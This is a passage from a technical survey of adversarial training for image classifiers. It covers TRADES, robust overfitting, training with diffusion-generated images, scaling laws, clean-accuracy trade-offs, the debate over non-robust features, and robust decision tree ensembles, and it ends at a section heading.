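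Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, a loss of this form gives an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. The extension to ten classes has no such proof. In their tests, a network trained with TRADES was 56.61% accurate under 20 steps of PGD and still 56.43% accurate under 1,000 steps. Mądry's network was 47.04% accurate under 20 steps. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

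### Robust overfitting

Most of that nine-point lead had a simpler cause, overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. It peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the network kept improving on attacked training images.

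Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. It is more gradual than the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training and affects PGD training and TRADES as well as one-step methods. It is rare in ordinary training, so practitioners were used to training for as long as they could. The table gives accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
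|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The published result for TRADES depended on stopping training early. When Rice and colleagues ran its code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They also stopped plain PGD training at its best point and tested it with the same network design and attack that Zhang's group had used for TRADES. It reached 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. The earlier comparison had used a TRADES network saved at its peak but a PGD network trained well past its peak. Rice and colleagues concluded that PGD training with early stopping could match virtually all the recent improvements on it.

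Using test results to choose when to stop training gives a method an unfair advantage, but the advantage here was small. A smaller network reached 53.1% robust accuracy when the stopping point was chosen using 1,000 held-out training images, and 53.3% when it was chosen using the test set.

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline. Larger networks were more robust at their peak but declined too. Penalties on large weights, blanking out patches of the training images (cutout), and blending pairs of images (mixup) did no better than early stopping, and adding early stopping to them helped little. Only extra images clearly helped, raising the smaller network's best result to 59.8%.

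TRADES did not disappear. Wang, Bartoldson and Huang all used it for their CIFAR-10 networks, with β = 5.

### More images

Robust overfitting and the wide gap that Mądry's group had seen between training and test results suggest that 50,000 training images are too few.

The first remedy was to add real photographs to the training set. Several groups took unlabelled pictures from a web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best known model reached 65.87% with such images and 57.14% without them. The collection later went offline because it contained offensive pictures.

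Gowal and colleagues used generated images instead of additional photographs. They trained an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, labelled the generator's output with the classifier, and ran adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images. The table shows how a million images from each generator affected a WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match.

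| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.44% |
| Random draws from a Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Even the Gaussian images helped, though they are little more than coloured blurs. FID does not fully explain the ranking, since StyleGAN2 has a better score than DDPM but gave a smaller gain. Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. They looked for each generated image's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other generated images. For DDPM, 29% of the neighbours were training images and 29% were test images, so its images were about as close to unseen images as to those in the training set. For mixup, the figures were 90% and 4%, which may be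 why it adds so little. Mixup can still be useful in the right combination. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports significant gains from simple image alterations when training also averages the model's weights.

The labels do not have to be very accurate. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with labels from a classifier that was only 74% accurate reached 59.83% robust accuracy, above the previous record for networks trained without extra photographs.

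Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training method but used EDM, a newer diffusion model. EDM generates images of a requested class, so each image comes with a label. The next table combines the two groups' results. An epoch means 50,000 images, whether original or generated.

| Generator | Generated images | Epochs | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 54.44% | 57.14% |
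| DDPM | 1 million | 400 | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| EDM | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% | 65.54% |
| EDM | 5 million | 800 | | 67.92% |
| EDM | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | |
| EDM | 50 million | 1,600 or 2,000 | 67.17% | 70.69% |

A million EDM images raised the smaller network's robustness as much as 100 million DDPM images did. Image quality could explain this, but so could selection, because Wang and colleagues kept only the million images that an ordinary classifier scored highest out of five million candidates.

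The effect of the number of images is hard to isolate because training time usually grew with it. In the one exception, the smaller network did slightly better with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs than with 50 million images and 1,600 epochs. At that scale, longer training can evidently make up for fewer images. It could not with the original 50,000 images, where robust overfitting set in, but Wang and colleagues found that EDM images eliminated this overfitting.

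### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects systematically. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. Seven generator settings provided images of different quality, and the networks saw nearly every image only once. For a perfect generator, with an FID of zero, the fitted law is

L = 0.48 + 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23

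Here L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. For an imperfect generator, 0.48 is multiplied by (1 + FID)^0.16 and 9.89 by (1 + FID)^−0.28. Poorer images therefore raise the floor and leave less to gain from adding more of them. A straight line fitted to the same experiments converts loss into accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L

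As N and D grow without limit, L approaches 0.48 and accuracy approaches 90%. For the best generator in the study, with an FID of 1.65, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 84%. With that generator, the law predicts about 71% accuracy for the largest network trained on 100 million images. Ten times as many images would add roughly three points, and a network ten times as large would add two. These predictions are for a PGD attack, under which accuracy is about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

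An adversarial training step with ten attack steps needs about nine times the computation of an ordinary training step. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. By this formula, the record network of 2024 took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. The law predicts about 80% with 10²⁵ operations, some 7,000 times as many, and a generator of similar quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

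The longer projections are uncertain because a budget of 10³⁰ operations is about four billion times that of the largest run used to fit the law. The study also tried two other formulas, and at 10²⁵ operations their predicted losses correspond to accuracies of 79% and 88%. The higher figure comes from a formula with no floor on the loss, so the data alone do not determine the ceiling on accuracy. The constants also come from WideResNets trained with one method. Bartoldson and colleagues expect progress to come from better algorithms and architectures, not from scale alone.

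The laws were useful at realistic budgets. According to them, network size and data should increase at about the same rate when the images are good, and Wang's record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for Wang's network of 267 million weights. The 73.71% result came from a network of 366 million weights and 500 million training samples. Another network reached 71.7% with no original CIFAR-10 photographs in its own training data.

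### The comparison with people

The predicted ceiling is close to the estimated human accuracy of about 90% on images altered to fool the 2024 record network. Bartoldson and colleagues take this agreement as support for the ceiling. They judged that 727 of the images no longer fit their labels, and on 39% of these, the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer.

The three raters also did worse on the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, averaging about 64% accuracy, 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. But these images came from an attack on one network. Attacking another network would produce different images, on which human accuracy could be higher or lower, so the match between the two figures may be partly coincidence.

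Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 points either way, so ambiguous images do not explain why the network does worse than people.

### Learning from a diffusion model's features

Huang and colleagues made further use of the diffusion model that generates the training images. To remove noise from a picture, such a model first computes internal features that describe its content. Their method, diffusion representation alignment (DRA), trains the classifier to produce similar features under attack:

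1. Attack the training image as usual and record the classifier's features for the altered version.
2. Add a little noise to the unaltered image and record the features that the diffusion model, with its weights fixed, computes from it.
3. Pass the classifier's features through a small extra network that translates them into the diffusion model's format.
4. Add a term to the training loss that rewards a high cosine similarity between the two sets of features.

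DRA is used only during training, so it does not slow the classifier's predictions or make them random. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet. The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack with and without DRA, using generated images in every case. A vision transformer (ViT) processes an image as a sequence of patches, and ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design.

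| Dataset and budget | Network | Without DRA | With DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 35.72% | 36.27% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 | 36.52% | 37.43% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | 54.88% | 55.53% |

When generated images are also used, DRA's gains on CIFAR-10 are consistent but small, well under a tenth of what the generated images had added. Without generated images, DRA raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%. This larger gain suggests that DRA and generated images provide some of the same information. Clean accuracy rose in every comparison. The best CIFAR-10 result, 72.03%, is still below the 73.71% reached in 2024, though Huang and colleagues used at most 50 million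 generated images.

To test whether any network trained on noisy images could serve as the model to imitate, they trained a classifier of the same design as the diffusion model's encoder on equally noisy images, then aligned the adversarially trained classifier with it. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without alignment and 64.09% with alignment to the diffusion model. Learning to remove noise therefore seems to matter more than exposure to noisy images alone. On ImageNet, aligning with features from three widely used image models, DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, made training collapse within a few epochs.

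Two other proposals from 2026 are harder to compare with these results. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, choose training perturbations that change the whole list of class probabilities as much as possible, because a higher loss need not change the network's answer. They ran AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so their figures are not comparable with those for 8/255. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces a robust network's last layer with one that measures distances to a typical example of each class. Some of these examples depend on the other images in the batch and on a step that has no useful gradient, so Wang had to devise a special attack to test the modified network.

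### ImageNet

Generated images at first helped little on ImageNet, which already has more than a million training photographs. In 2021, Gowal's group used them to raise the robust accuracy of a ResNet-152 from only 44.44% to 45.30% at a budget of 4/255. Huang and colleagues achieved larger gains with four million images from a newer diffusion model. Without DRA, these images raised ConvNeXt-B from 49.40% to 54.34% and ViT-B/16 from 51.62% to 54.88%.

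Both of their networks also started from DINOv3 weights, which had already been trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. A ViT-B/16 that started from random weights reached 48.06%, almost seven points below the pretrained version. DRA closed about two points of that gap, so pretraining contributed more to this network's robustness on ImageNet than either generated images or feature alignment did.

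## What adversarial training costs and what it leaves unprotected

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying unaltered images. Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network, for example, lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on such images. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is inevitable. Adversarial training also multiplies the computation needed for training, and it protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

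### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust training rarely report how well an ordinary network classifies the same images. In July 2026 Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The table gives their average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the best ordinary model for each dataset and to ordinary networks of the same design.

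| Dataset and budget | Models | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against the same or a similar design | Loss against exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model reflects both the accuracy lost to robustness and the advantage of better designs. The last column is a fairer comparison, but for CIFAR-100 it covers only ten models. Where nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for a design, Bunzel used the accuracy of a related design, such as WideResNet-40-8 for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. About a quarter of the models on the CIFAR ℓ∞ leaderboards also used extra training data, so the loss of accuracy with equal data may be larger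 than these figures.

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of new CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ leaderboard rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 91.42% in 2024, and the average for ImageNet models rose from 60.25% to 77.35%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, which its developers modified after training, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. One ImageNet model had a clean accuracy 0.39 percentage points higher than its ordinarily trained counterpart, although Bunzel took the counterpart's figure from a model trained with an older recipe.

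### Counting the passes

An ordinary weight update takes one forward and one backward pass. PGD with k steps adds k more pairs of passes, for a total of k + 1. Mądry's MNIST training used 40 steps, so each update took 41 pairs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested three ImageNet networks trained for 300 epochs with three-step PGD, which takes as many passes as 1,200 ordinary epochs.

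This count slightly overstates the computation, because the attack doesn't compute weight gradients. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of work, and a backward pass takes one unit to carry the gradient back to the pixels and another to compute the weight gradients. An ordinary update then takes three units, and an attack step takes two. Ten attack steps and an update take 23 units, or 7.7 times as many as an ordinary update. TRADES also processes the unaltered image, which raises the total to 26 units, or 8.7 times as many. This agrees with the factor of about nine that Bartoldson's group reported.

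### A problem with an unavoidable trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. Every input belongs to class 1 or −1. One reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

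Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average's expected value is three standard deviations from zero and the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. The reliable feature is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak features.

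An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. The same attacker cannot change the reliable feature from 1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is still 95% accurate.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Suppose the attacker alters an input of class 1 whose reliable feature is correct. The reliable feature still indicates class 1, but the weak features now indicate class −1. An unaltered input of class −1 with a wrong reliable feature looks the same, so the classifier must give both inputs the same answer and get one wrong. The reliable feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so each error avoided on unaltered inputs can cause 19 under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, regardless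 of the amount of training data. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" compares ordinary and adversarial training in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the strongly related pixels was also robust. The paper also reports that adversarial training improved deep networks' accuracy on clean images when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when the networks trained on the full dataset.

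### Whether real images have this problem

In the example, the noise has no upper limit, so inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in real images. For every training image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, almost seven times the usual budget of 8/255. On SVHN, after they removed three faulty images, it was 0.094, three times the budget.

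They then proved that if images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every change of up to r. This classifier chooses the class of the nearest possible image. A change of size r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so no smaller change can alter the answer. Based on the CIFAR-10 measurements, r could be 0.106.

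The classifier in this proof requires every possible image of each class, but a real network has only a finite set of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem shows that the robust classifier need not be learnable. Human perception also sets a limit, since Bartoldson's raters no longer recognised the original class in some images altered within the 8/255 budget.

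Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to current training methods, particularly to how much worse robust networks do on new images than on training images. Adding dropout to TRADES raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 84.69%, still nine points below an ordinary network's. With plain PGD training, dropout improved clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robust accuracy. Better generalisation therefore helped, but was far from enough to remove the trade-off.

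### Robustness needs more examples

A shortage of training images could explain why a robust classifier is hard to learn even if one exists. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes with opposite average patterns and added Gaussian noise to every value.

Suppose an input has 10,000 values, each value of the pattern is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. A learner sees one example and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier. On new inputs, the correct class wins by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,650, so errors are extremely rare.

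But these weights are mostly noise. Their average size is 3.3, whereas the true pattern has values of size 1. An attacker who can change each input value by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 × 10,000 × 3.3, or about 16,500, which is enough to reverse nearly every answer. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels and the average size of the weights falls to 1.3. The attack then lowers the score by only about 6,500, and the classifier resists it.

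Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the number of training examples needed for robustness grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of values in each input, while one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. No training method can avoid this growth, though one might reduce the number of examples by up to a factor of log d.

The result depends on the data. If every value is exactly 1 or −1, a classifier can round each altered value back to the nearer of the two, and one example is again enough for robustness. MNIST images come close to having only two pixel values, and adding a thresholding step to an MNIST network nearly matched the best robustness then known for a budget of 0.1.

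The large gains from generated images fit this account. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, show that much of the extra data can be unlabelled. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can lower a robust model's clean accuracy.

Enough data removes the difficulty in the problem that Schmidt's group studied, but no amount removes it in the one that Tsipras's group constructed. The rise in clean accuracy since 2020 suggests that a good part of the loss came from limited data and poor training methods, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining loss is inherent.

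### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ordinary networks may resemble the classifier that relied on thousands of weak features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain many patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. They call such a pattern a non-robust feature if a small change to the image can remove or reverse its relation to the label. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, visible or not, and an attacker can then alter the invisible ones.

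To test this, they trained a network on images with apparently wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original dataset.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "frog" for every dog.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the altered images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

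The table shows the new network's accuracy. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With the fixed rule, the network correctly classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, when guessing would have given 10%. This result is the more surprising one, because if every altered dog is labelled "frog", a network that learns from visible shapes should call real dogs frogs. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class of unaltered photographs.

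Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy under attack.

### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of visible features. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the images with random targets, so such traces account for part of the 63.3%. The same classifier reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the images with targets set by the fixed rule, so the traces do not explain the 43.7%.

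Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. The attack pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten others on the correct answer. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on Nakkiran's relabelled examples reached 2.5% accuracy on the original test set, while one trained on PGD examples reached 23.7%.

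Nakkiran also trained a fragile network on data that had no fragile features. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But a deep network that had memorised the wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that adversarial examples can also come from overfitting and other faults. They claimed only that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing those faults would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. They also saw Nakkiran's result as evidence that adversarial examples transfer because networks share such features. Eric Wallace had objected that the new network might just be copying what the original network had learned. They agreed that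 it was learning the same features, but replied that these could have helped on real test images only if they were predictive. This is a good answer, and the experiment supports the limited claim well, but the experiment does not show what share of adversarial examples comes from such features.

The feature account and Goodfellow's linear explanation are compatible. The linear explanation describes how many small changes add up to a large one, while the feature account explains why the network relies on the changed patterns. Both apply in the problem Tsipras's group constructed, where a linear classifier adds up weakly predictive features. They differ on the role of the data. Networks of the same kind became much more robust when Ilyas's group changed only their training images, so near-linear units cannot be the whole cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025)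 proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

### Other norms and larger budgets

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 96.4 in the ℓ1 norm, but only if the attacker spreads the change over every value. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) allowed an ℓ1 change of only 4 but let the attacker concentrate it, for example by moving four values from 0 to 1. The table shows accuracies calculated from the success rates of the paper's ℓ1 version of APGD.

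| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 3.8% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | XCiT-S12 | 90.1% | 64.4% |
| Against several norms | PreActResNet-18 | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Against ℓ1 changes | PreActResNet-18 | 87.1% | 79.5% |

Training against ℓ∞ changes gave considerable protection from this small ℓ1 attack, but less than training that included the ℓ1 norm. One network was trained against several norms with a method called MSD, which tries a step for each norm and takes the one that raises the loss most. That network's clean accuracy was five points lower than that of the network trained only against ℓ1 changes. The training recipes and some of the network designs differ, so these gaps are only a rough measure of the norm's effect.

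Shirian and colleagues then limited how far the attacker could change any single value. On ordinary networks, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success with limits of 32/255 or less, so they did not need large local changes. On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, APGD lost more than 5% of its success even with a limit of 64/255, as one would expect if the network had learned to resist small changes everywhere. But another ℓ1 attack, SLIDE, kept 97% of its success under the same limit, so the result depends partly on the attack.

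Adversarial training also protects less well against perturbations larger than those used in training. In Tsipras's constructed problem, the robust classifier resists any change smaller than 1 but fails once the attacker can make changes large enough to reverse the reliable feature.

### Rotations, patches and physical objects

Many realistic attacks fall outside all of these budgets. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can change all 75 of its colour values by the full range. That change can have an ℓ2 length of 8.7, which is 17 times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget. Slight rotations and shifts also exceed the budgets, and Logan Engstrom's group has fooled classifiers with these alone.

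An attacker who alters a physical object faces no limit on how much the pixels change, but the alteration must work across distances, angles and lighting. Athalye's group developed expectation over transformation, which uses many simulated views of an object to find such alterations. Training against small pixel changes does not assure protection against these attacks. A defender has to include them in the set of permitted changes and test the network on them separately.

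### Whether robust networks see as people do

Small pixel changes rarely affect what people see, so a network that learns to ignore them might rely on the same features as people. Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence for this. In adversarially trained networks, the loss gradient follows edges and other recognisable parts of the image, while in ordinary networks it looks like noise. When they attacked adversarially trained networks with perturbations far larger than those used in training, the altered images often looked like members of another class. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that used images the two kinds of network classified differently. People tended to agree with the adversarially trained networks.

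In November 2026 Reznik and colleagues took four robust ImageNet networks, trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0–86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice no more often than chance.

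These figures are so close to 50% partly because of the design. When two networks give opposite answers, only one can agree with a person, so their average agreement has to be about one half. A simulation confirmed that a single network could still have scored about 86% if it had categorised the pictures as people do, but none did.

A fairer estimate comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to generate the pictures. Their average agreement with individual people was 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between two people. Agreement did not rise significantly with a model's robust accuracy. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training images, and many of the generated pictures were far from any of them.

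The experiment did not include ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought these models closer to human judgement. It does show that a model can rank high on the robustness leaderboard and still have categories quite unlike a person's.

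## Robust decision trees compared with neural networks

Nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy of a large neural network, so most figures for adversarial training come from testing against known attacks, and stronger attacks could lower them. Decision trees are simple enough that their robust accuracy can be computed exactly or closely bounded, and researchers have adapted much of the work on neural networks to them.

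A decision tree classifies an input by repeatedly checking whether a single feature, such as a pixel value or a customer's age, is below a fixed threshold. The result of each check determines which comes next, and the path ends at a leaf, which holds a score. Single trees are often inaccurate, so practitioners combine many. A random forest averages the scores of trees trained on random samples of the data. A boosted ensemble adds up the scores of trees trained one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. With two classes, labelled 1 and −1, the sign of the total gives the predicted class.

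### Pushing a value across a threshold

Suppose a tree separates ink from blank paper by checking whether a pixel's value is below 0.02. A blank pixel has the value 0, so a change of 0.02 sends the image down the other branch. Ordinary training does nothing to avoid such thresholds. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, trained boosted trees to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and found that almost all the thresholds were very close to 0 or 1.

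FGSM and PGD cannot exploit this weakness because they rely on gradients. A tree's score is constant until an input value crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The adversarial examples still exist, as they do for the cleaning defences that obfuscate gradients, and an attacker can look for them in other ways.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) showed how to find exactly the smallest change that makes a tree ensemble misclassify an input. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and every input in a box gets the same score. To reach a box with the least change, an attacker moves each feature that lies outside it just past the box's nearest edge. A single tree has one box per leaf, so a program can check them all. In an ensemble, the leaves of different trees overlap, and five thresholds for each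 of MNIST's 784 pixels give 6^784 boxes, or about 10^610, which is too many to check one by one.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the search is NP-hard for ensembles, but they made it practical for many models by writing it as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a standard kind of optimisation problem with linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their program has four parts:

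- A variable for each comparison is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. Constraints keep these consistent, since a value below 0.3 is also below 0.5.
- A variable for each leaf shows whether the input reaches it. Exactly one leaf per tree can be active, and it must agree with the comparisons.
- The scores of the active leaves must add up to the wrong class.
- The solver minimises the size of the change in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

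The solver rules out large groups of boxes at once. If it finishes, its answer is both an attack and a proof that no smaller change works.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested several models on 100 images of the digits 2 and 6. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest were easier to fool than every other model in all four norms, although they misclassified at most 0.25% of unaltered test images. The comparison with a neural network was uneven, because the researchers calculated the exact size of the smallest change that would fool the trees, but tested the network only with an attack, which can miss smaller changes. However, they also did the exact calculation for a combination of linear classifiers, which was more robust than the trees and about as robust as the network appeared to be. The difference in method therefore doesn't explain the trees' weakness.

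An attack can also make trees look more robust than they are if it misses the smallest changes that alter their predictions. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares two attacks on a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, using the same settings for both. An attack that needs only the predicted class found ℓ∞ changes averaging 0.168, while exact search found changes averaging 0.064.

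### Choosing a split for the worst case

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried adversarial training. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels of every training image to fool the current ensemble. The final ensemble resisted ℓ0 changes well but became easier to fool with changes measured in the other three norms. Chen and colleagues suggest this happens because boosting never revises a tree once it is added, so the early trees remain weak, whereas neural training keeps updating all the weights.

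They instead considered the attacker when choosing each split. Ordinary training picks the threshold that best separates the classes according to a score such as the Gini impurity. If one side of a split has shares p and q of the two classes, its impurity is

1 − p² − q²

This is 0 if the side has only one class and 0.5 if it has equal numbers of both. The score of a split is the average of this value over its two sides, weighted by the number of examples in each. Lower scores are better.

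With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can move any example within ε of a split's threshold to the other side. Robust training scores each candidate threshold under the most damaging arrangement of these examples, then picks the threshold with the best worst-case score. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, applied to one split at a time.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and six training examples each have a single feature. The values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 in class A, and 0.56, 0.70 and 0.88 in class B. The table shows the thresholds midway between neighbouring values.

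| Threshold | Examples within 0.1 | Correct, no attack | Correct, worst case | Impurity, no attack | Impurity, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.53 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.63 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.79 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.53, which separates the classes perfectly. But an attacker can move the example at 0.50 above that threshold and the one at 0.56 below it, making two of the six answers wrong. Robust training sets the threshold at 0.35, which always misclassifies the example at 0.50, but no permitted change affects any other answer.

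With k examples near the threshold, there are 2ᵏ possible arrangements, too many to check at every split. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four: leave the examples where they are, move them all left, move them all right, or swap the two sides. In the example, the swap is the worst case, but in general the worst case may not be among these four.

### An exact score in constant time

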